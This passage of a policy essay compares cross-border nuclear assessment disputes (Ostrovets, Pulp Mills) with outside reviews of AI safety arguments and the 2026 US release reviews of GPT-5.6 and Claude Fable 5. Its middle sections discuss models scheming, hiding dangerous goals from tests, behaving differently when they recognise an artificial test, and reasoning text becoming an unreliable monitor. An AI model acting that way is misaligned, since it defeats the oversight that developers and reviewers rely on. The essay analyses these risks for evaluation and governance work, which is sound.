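This suggestion would have put the question to experts with no stake in the answer. The agency offers a review of a plant's site and of its design against outside hazards. Council of the EU (2018) papers record that Lithuania had repeatedly called on Belarus to accept the full review since construction began in 2013. The full review would have examined the criteria for choosing the site as well as the site's suitability. The criteria matter because a site can meet every engineering requirement and still be a worse choice than another 200 kilometres further from a capital city.

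According to the Lithuania Tribune, the Implementation Committee had raised five questions about the plant before the 2017 meeting and wanted a panel of experts, either joint Lithuanian and Belarusian or international, to look into them. A draft decision was to state that Belarus had still not answered key questions, such as its criteria for choosing the site. The meeting in Minsk, the Belarusian capital, adopted no decision. *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*, from Lithuania's foreign ministry, noted that the 2014 finding remained valid.

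The parties returned to the subject in February 2019 and this time reached a decision. *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, published by the Belarusian opposition news site Charter 97, quotes the central finding, which was that Belarus's assessment referred to alternative locations and criteria for choosing between them but did not give enough information to justify its choice.

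Belarus's foreign ministry (2019) replied that the Convention contains no criterion of "sufficient" information, that the committee had never specified the gaps, and that Belarus had not had a proper chance to comment on the claims. The first point is partly right. The Convention uses "sufficient" only for the exchange that precedes a dispute over notification, and sets no general test for a good enough assessment. But it does require a description of reasonable alternatives, including other locations where appropriate, and it requires reasons for the final decision. An assessment that names other sites without showing why they were rejected does not let a neighbouring state check the choice.

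The second point matters more for the design of a questioning right. If the committee did not specify what was missing, Belarus could not know what would satisfy it, and Lithuania could go on objecting indefinitely. A presiding officer in a hearing can resolve this in an afternoon by ordering a witness to produce, for example, the seismic comparison of three named sites. Under the Convention, the parties took almost five years after their first finding to identify the site comparison as the problem, and even that later finding left room for argument.

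The parties reaffirmed Belarus's breach in December 2020 and again in December 2023. The plant was operating by the time of the later decision, which Lithuania's environment ministry describes in *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) reports that Lithuanian officials cited the 2019 decision to justify refusing electricity from the plant. The refusal may have reduced Belarus's sales, but the reactors stayed at the same site.

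The two governments were still discussing the plant in late 2026. Their diplomats met in November, and the Lithuanian official who attended gave Belarus's plans for a third reactor as one reason for the talks, according to tv3.lt's *Svarbiausi dienos įvykiai glaustai*, a Lithuanian news summary.

### When the state of origin will not answer

A neighbouring state that gets no answer has few remedies. It can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration without the other state's fresh agreement only if both have accepted that route in advance. Otherwise the Convention requires them to negotiate, which has usually failed already. The neighbour can also use the compliance procedure, but the Convention describes it as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented" and contains no penalties.

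The Espoo compliance procedure is gentle because states that fear punishment may stay out of a treaty or stop reporting honestly, and a new member with a small environment ministry may need help more than blame. But this approach works much better for a state that has misunderstood its duties than for one that has decided not to perform them. Construction also continues during the procedure, so the state of origin gains from delay. By contrast, a developer awaiting an NRC licence for a new reactor usually has a reason to answer quickly.

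The Implementation Committee's findings also need political support. In June 2023 the French nuclear regulator extended the life of the old Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment, and Greenpeace complained. The Committee found France in breach in November 2025, subject to confirmation by the Meeting of the Parties in December 2026, according to the Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). In November 2026 environmental groups warned in a press release, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), that France intended to block the finding. The meeting's decision will come more than three years after the regulator approved the extension.

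States can also try to avoid the Convention's duties by citing secrecy or security. The Council of the EU's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026) records the EU's statements at a meeting in June. The committee had made findings about a barrier that Poland built in the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage site on its border with Belarus. The EU argued that border-security projects of this kind "are covered by" Article 2(8). That clause protects laws against releasing sensitive information but doesn't exempt whole projects, so the EU's reading stretches it considerably, even though Poland's border concerns are genuine. At the same meeting, the EU objected that wording proposed by Belarus about unclear provisions in the Convention could serve as an excuse for poor implementation.

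### Pulp Mills

The International Court of Justice considered similar duties in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a case between Argentina and Uruguay, neither of which is a party to the Convention. The two states share the river under a 1975 treaty that set up a joint commission. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world on its bank, over strong objections from Argentina. The mill had been running since November 2007 when the Court ruled in April 2010 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

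Under the 1975 treaty, Uruguay should have informed the joint commission before giving the initial environmental authorisation. At that stage, the commission needed only enough information to decide whether the treaty's procedure for cooperation applied. According to a summary by the International Court of Justice, the commission asked for this information but Uruguay did not send it for either of the two mills at issue, so Argentina won the procedural part of its case.

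Argentina lost its pollution claim because the Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to take proper care to keep the mill from polluting the river, according to Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*. In practice Argentina had to show that the mill was unsafe, whereas at the NRC the burden of proof lies with the applicant. The Court did not order Uruguay to close the mill. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, emphasises that the Court tied notification to a state's general duty to take care not to harm its neighbours. That makes failing to notify harder to defend, but it didn't change the outcome for Argentina.

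The Court also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before a proposed industrial activity goes ahead if it could cause significant harm across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource" (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database). This duty doesn't depend on joining the Espoo Convention. But the Court found that general international law did not specify what an assessment must contain, and left that to each state's own law. A government could therefore satisfy the rule with an assessment that omits the question its neighbour most wants answered. The Espoo Convention is much more demanding because it requires the assumptions and gaps in knowledge to be documented.

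Neither instrument would be easy to use for frontier AI. The Convention does not include software in its list of activities. It also defines a cross-border impact as one with a physical origin in another party's territory, and excludes purely global impacts. A model might run on servers in a dozen countries, and some of the harms governments fear from it would be global. Countries outside the UNECE region, such as China, cannot join yet because an amendment that would admit them still needs ratification. In June 2026 the EU urged Britain and Armenia to ratify it. The Pulp Mills rule is broader, but the Court was considering factories on a river, and the developer's home state would still decide what the assessment covered. Governments that want the right to question a foreign developer's safety case would probably have to negotiate it separately, and would need to settle who can order an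 answer before the model is released.

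## Outside reviews of safety arguments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Outsiders have no hearing where they can question an AI developer, so some have put their questions in written reviews. In April 2026 a team working almost entirely from public documents published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports at the company's invitation, with access to confidential material. Both groups found real weaknesses, but the companies decided how much of the criticism to answer.

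### Google DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. It covered the risk of scheming by the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning that the model would covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued first that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It argued second that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, and that lacking either one would be enough. If both claims hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. This is an inability argument, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched.

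*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people examined this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but had no other contact with them.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped develop. It requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. They then went through the argument step by step listing defeaters (reasons it might fail), looked for real events that contradicted it, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the parts the conclusion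 depended on most.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's opposite bias. Their findings therefore resemble an objector's case more than a judge's ruling. They also praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do, and attributed the gaps in it to the immaturity of the whole field.

### The questions the gaps raise

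Most of the gaps translate directly into questions that an authority could require a developer to answer.

- How much damage counts as severe harm? Google DeepMind didn't define the term in the safety case. In another paper it left the threshold open because it thought society should decide. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A developer can leave society to decide what is acceptable and still state the figure its own argument assumes.
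- Which system does the claim cover? The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it. A model that fails a task without tools may succeed with them, so the test results mean little until the developer answers.
- Who will use the model, and for what? Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case covered "internal deployment". That could mean the AI laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A full answer would name the teams, their tasks, the model's permissions and the people who oversee it.
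- Which decision does the document support? The company cited it in the model card, the summary it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its later safety framework describes its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory, and the reviewers could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the release.
- What would make the company withdraw the argument? Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors, within four months. But situational awareness also makes a model more useful, so the company had commercial reasons to build an ability whose absence the argument relied on. An answer would name the test result that ends the argument's validity.

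How harshly to judge the document depends partly on whether Google DeepMind relied on it. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but a research paper could reasonably omit some of the material they found missing. In an approval proceeding, the developer's reliance on the safety case would be clear because the developer would file it in support of a particular application.

Most of these questions would probably count as contentions of omission under the NRC's new rule, and getting the developer to supply the missing material would be a good result here. Google DeepMind could probably have answered each question in a page, and the reviewers could then have spent their time on the harder question of whether the answers were right. The reviewers report that many of the gaps were obvious on a first reading. Because they could not go back and forth with the company, they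 spent much of their effort reconstructing what it had left out, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how harm might occur. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's stated reason for thinking that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The company reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their employers, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company's published paper contained neither, only a short paragraph making the comparison.

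The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, someone with access to an important system made one bad change, without needing stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to catch it.

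Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, while CrowdStrike's was above it. Both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate sabotage, which oversight of employees is partly meant to catch. This difference would be a good defense if the company had limited its main claim to harm from scheming. But its published claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, and the reviewers understood this broad wording to be intentional. The accidents also show that a single change can do its damage before anyone has time to react, whether or not the harm was intended.

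Outside reviewers could usefully ask Google which of its controls would have stopped an update like CrowdStrike's, and whether that control also applies to code the model writes. Google may well have a convincing answer. If it had a duty to answer, its reply would either resolve the objection or make it much more precise.

The reviewers found the test results more persuasive. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The argument lacks a reason to think that the tasks predict behaviour in real use. Toxicologists have to give a similar reason when they apply results in rats to people, and the objectors to aspartame could at least argue about it before a board.

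### What METR saw in 2025

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and usage credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its first full review of an Anthropic risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

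Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by its own staff, samples of its test data and internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's capabilities. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each. One was that Anthropic had told METR everything Anthropic's researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Such a checklist stops a developer from leaving something out because nobody thought to ask about it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not the answers, which METR could not publish.

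Anthropic revised parts of the report after a follow-up question from METR. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises certain kinds of reasoning during training, the text may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure of this kind on its models had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic had not looked closely enough until METR asked again. A single round of written questions would have left the error in place.

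METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not verify some of Anthropic's figures for the computation behind the models.

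An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some issues in the published version were new, so more of the earlier ones were dropped than the totals suggest. METR still thought that Anthropic was overconfident about what its tests and monitoring could rule out, and that it had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. These concerns did not change METR's overall view that the risk was low.

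### Changes and disputes in 2026

In February 2026 METR began reviewing a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report within another week. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. In one of the significant issues, METR had said that Anthropic should specify, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

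In the updated version, METR fully accepted Anthropic's claim that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, but remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from the company's tests. METR worried mainly that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it, and wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened.

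METR questioned a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the model could not yet do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. According to the card, three of the employees had originally said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

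Anthropic may have had a good reason to follow up, for example if the five respondents had misread the question. But METR pointed out that the follow-up may have put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much without a fuller description. The system card was public, so anyone could have found the discrepancy, but only Anthropic could explain what happened in the follow-up. METR's objection remained after the revision. A presiding officer could have ordered the company to produce the messages.

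Anthropic left some of its private answers to METR out of the public risk report. For instance, it told METR that one set of published experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse on them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the others.

The sharpest disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether its models could automate research and development in ways that led to catastrophe. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low. It criticised another use of a staff survey, partly for its small sample, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also thought the company had overlooked the danger that AI could speed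 up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), written after Anthropic proposed changes, repeats this judgement of the original report.

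Reviewers got deeper access later in the year, but the public could check less of what they found. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using employee interviews and internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News reported that redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

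Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious because publishing the details could increase the risk that METR was measuring. In 2025, by contrast, METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and justified. A protective order could let a second group of experts check such findings without publishing them.

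### Risk reports or safety cases

The two sets of reviews examined different kinds of document, and people who want more openness from AI companies disagree about which to ask for. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for risk reports. Such a report would gather all the important evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and places where the evidence can't rule a risk out. It would not have to conclude how large the risk is.

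Redwood Research's main reason is that someone writing a safety case has to argue that a model is safe, and so will tend to look for evidence that it is. This pressure is stronger if the company will release the model anyway. Redwood Research also doubts that companies will write safety cases strong enough to cover the worst risks, so it expects the underlying evidence to matter more. And because experts disagree so much about those risks, a collection of evidence is useful to all of them, unlike an argument built on one side's assumptions.

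The reply is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about future risks will be sparse, and companies can choose not to look for embarrassing evidence. A company that hasn't looked will do well if others have to show that its model is dangerous, but not if it has to show that the model is safe. Requiring companies to show safety gives outsiders a reason to demand a pause, while requiring proof of danger can make it sound as if there is no reason to worry.

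Redwood Research accepts that the burden should lie with developers, but expects that emphasising safety cases would in practice produce bad ones. It doubts that pointing out a bad one would lead to strong action. It suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

In its May review, METR thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but that its conclusion was right. If developers bear the burden of proof, Anthropic's report fails and the company has to do more work, but if the aim is the best estimate of the risk, the conclusion stands. Redwood Research's prediction looks sound where no authority can refuse permission, because a finding of inadequate evidence then has no automatic consequence. Its argument is weaker for an approval proceeding, where the authority could refuse, as the NRC can.

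The two companies' documents are also more alike than their names suggest. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but it uses them to argue for a conclusion about the level of risk. METR challenged that argument step by step, as the other team did with Google DeepMind's. A questioner needs the argument to see which steps have to hold, and needs incident records and dissenting staff because they may show that one of those steps doesn't.

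Redwood Research also suggests that several outside groups could review a nearly unredacted report. Groups might qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or getting a government's nomination. They would have to show that they could keep secrets, and their members might have to promise not to take money from AI companies for five years. A deposit would discourage frivolous applications but favour rich groups. A signature requirement would favour popular groups, which may lack the necessary experts. These tests would at least avoid the problem of standing.

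### What an invited reviewer cannot do

None of these reviewers could require the developer to answer. The team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case does not report any reply to its list of gaps. METR got answers because Anthropic chose to give them. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review of its risk reports, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

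The outside reviewers could not set a deadline either. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case appeared about 11 months after the company published it. METR's reviews of the Opus models came after the models' release, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who had to report before approval would not have that reassurance, and would need better tests or would more often have to call the evidence inconclusive.

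Reviewers also could not block a decision. If METR had concluded in March that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, it could have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and tried to publish its reasons. But the terms of the pilot let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR made only one change before publication, rewording a minor issue to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

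Reviews by invitation have advantages that a legal right to question might lose. METR's staff questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and produced a draft review in two weeks, when a petitioner at the NRC would still have been working on a contention. Anthropic also volunteered that some of its experiments were flawed, which a company preparing for litigation might not have disclosed. A right to question would work best as a fallback for when a developer refuses to answer or answers poorly, so that most exchanges could stay informal.

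When outside review depends on invitations alone, the more open companies face the most criticism. METR could catch Anthropic's miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had published a risk report and asked for a review. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worried that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing such documents. A law guaranteeing evaluators access, which some American legislators have proposed, would reduce this disadvantage because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing less.

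## The US government's 2026 release reviews of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

METR could question Anthropic only because the company let it. US officials had also tested some models by agreement, but in June 2026 they began to control when companies could release new ones. Within a month they had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. They questioned the developers in private, and outsiders took no part.

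### The June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model but limited its release because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed some federal officials, and the White House began to back some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

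*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

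The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. It also described likely gaps, for example if a major developer declined to take part or 30 days proved too short.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model in the Mythos class, in June. The company had reportedly worked with the government beforehand to look for security flaws, and officials did not object when it announced the release. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information.

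On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign users from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on Fable around the start of July. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) says the shutdown lasted 19 days and points out that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on.

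It is unclear why officials acted after the release rather than before. They may have learned of a new danger. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. A published record of what officials asked before the release, and what Anthropic answered, would help show whether officials had missed something or changed their minds for another reason.

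### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in late June. After it showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, they asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Decoder reports that this request came out of talks with two White House offices, which deal with cybersecurity and science policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this limited preview. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead until more agencies had agreed.

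The preview began on 26 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran further safety tests, and OpenAI met with officials several times. The company also sent technical experts to stay in Washington during the review and answer questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. On 8 July news came that the administration had cleared the models, and OpenAI planned to launch them the next day.

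This way of questioning a developer has strengths. The testers had the model and could put follow-up questions to the people who knew it best. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had neither advantage. The government's review took about two weeks, whereas the NRC expects even its simplest contested hearings to take several months. But neither the government nor OpenAI has published the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the officials pressed.

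### The framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials did not plan to publish the framework, leaving other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess at its contents.

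Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would show who had used it. Officials from across the administration would carry out the review.

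The companies had some say in the rules. A second Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that they received a draft and sent back changes. Officials then showed them the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been relying on memory. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says the leading companies had not seen the details before the August meeting, so they may have commented on an early outline.

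In August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first release of records ran to 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. After Protect Democracy narrowed its request, the government found 30 records, and on 30 October it withheld all of them.

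Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of those records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. They run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners two months after they cleared GPT-5.6 itself. The record that the government cites for the framework's legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May.

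No revised framework had become public by early December. Meanwhile, Trump and six companies had signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

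Outsiders may have more of a say in the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced in October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Those consulted could raise general concerns, but there is no indication that they could question a developer about a particular model.

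### The reviews against the seven questions

Only officials could question the developers, and they could do so in person and at length. The order concerns cyber capabilities, so the review might not cover the concerns of a biosecurity charity that doubts a developer's tests of whether its model helps people make pathogens, even if the charity could take part. The charity would also have no documents to work from. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

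OpenAI had no legal duty to answer officials, but it had a strong commercial reason to, because it wanted a full release. Commercial pressure can get answers faster than a court order, but only for those who can delay the release, which third parties cannot.

The framework also lacks a presiding officer like the NRC's licensing boards. Lutnick's call to Altman suggests that in June even the agencies had not settled whose agreement OpenAI needed. The answers also have no defined effect. Officials could clear a model or keep it restricted without citing a published standard, and they gave no public reasons for clearing GPT-5.6.

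### The licensing charge

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the reviews are voluntary in name only. It says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without authority from Congress. The government had just taken a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI could hardly treat a request to delay as optional. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it fears that a president could use the same power to reward friends and punish critics.

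The reviews had much of the effect of licensing without the notice, record and hearing that usually come with it. OpenAI waited two weeks in the summer for permission to release GPT-5.6, as it would have in an approval proceeding. The order's disclaimer weighs against this comparison, and no law required OpenAI to wait. The government also took Fable off the market with export controls, which it could have used without the order. But a company deciding whether to comply will care more about what officials can do to it than about which legal power they would use.

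De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects that even the developer lacks basic protections. It doesn't know what makes a model "covered", when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out. If it disagrees with a decision, it has no right to written reasons and no other authority to appeal to. She proposes a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. This would protect developers from indefinite delay but leave third parties worse off if the time ran out before anyone had answered a serious question.

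The choice of trusted partners has drawn similar criticism. By August roughly 100 organisations had early access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy thinks researchers, smaller companies and civil-society groups will never be able to negotiate for early access. Without it, anyone who wants to question a safety case has to rely on the developer's description of the model instead of testing it.

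Smaller AI companies have a different complaint. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Businesses that have never seen the rules can't prepare for them, while their largest competitors helped edit them. Andrew Ferguson warned about a similar "moat".

### The case for speed and secrecy

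Trump said in May that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Events in June gave some support to this worry. While the government was restricting Fable and GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM 5.2, which businesses can download for free and run on their own servers. Customers who could not get Fable or GPT-5.6 could use GLM 5.2 instead, though no American official had cleared it.

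OpenAI cooperated, but Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company wanted a more sustainable approach for later releases. A voluntary process at least lets officials change their tests as quickly as the models change, whereas a formal rule can take years to amend.

The government's strongest argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew exactly how the NSA measured hacking ability could train a model to score low, and an attacker could learn which techniques the government worries about. In the records case, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and said it had drawn up the list of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Hackers could also use a public list to choose which organisations to target for access to a powerful model.

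These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the partners' names. They justify much less well hiding the deadline, the name of the deciding official or the kinds of capability that trigger a review. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An official quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast even unclassified material, which suggests that some of the hidden material could be public.

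### Why outsiders have little to take to court

No known court ruling addresses whether a third party can challenge one of these reviews. The following analysis is an inference from the order's text and general US administrative law.

Suppose a group of hospitals believes that CAISI overlooked GPT-5.6's ability to break into medical networks, and asks a court to cancel the July clearance. The executive order, like most, creates no right that "any party" can enforce against the government, so the hospitals would have to rely on a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge final agency action, but the government would argue that the clearance doesn't qualify because OpenAI never legally needed it.

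Winning might not help the hospitals either, because OpenAI could lawfully go on selling the model even if a court cancelled this clearance. A reactor operator, by contrast, has to stop if a court cancels its licence. Federal courts generally won't hear a case when a favourable ruling would not relieve the harm. The hospitals could ask the court to make officials restrict the model, but courts rarely order an agency to use an enforcement power that the law leaves to its discretion.

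The hospitals' best argument would be that the clearance was really a licence, because the act defines licences broadly. This argument is stronger the more convincing the charge of de facto licensing is. The government would point to the order's disclaimer. The act's main safeguards for licence applications also apply only to licences "required by law". Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November that would make NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A compulsory review would give a court more to examine, even if outsiders had no part in it.

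Anthropic had a firmer basis for a challenge than the hospitals would have, because the export controls on Fable were compulsory. But if Commerce acted under the main export-control statute, Congress has exempted its decision from most of the ordinary grounds for court review.

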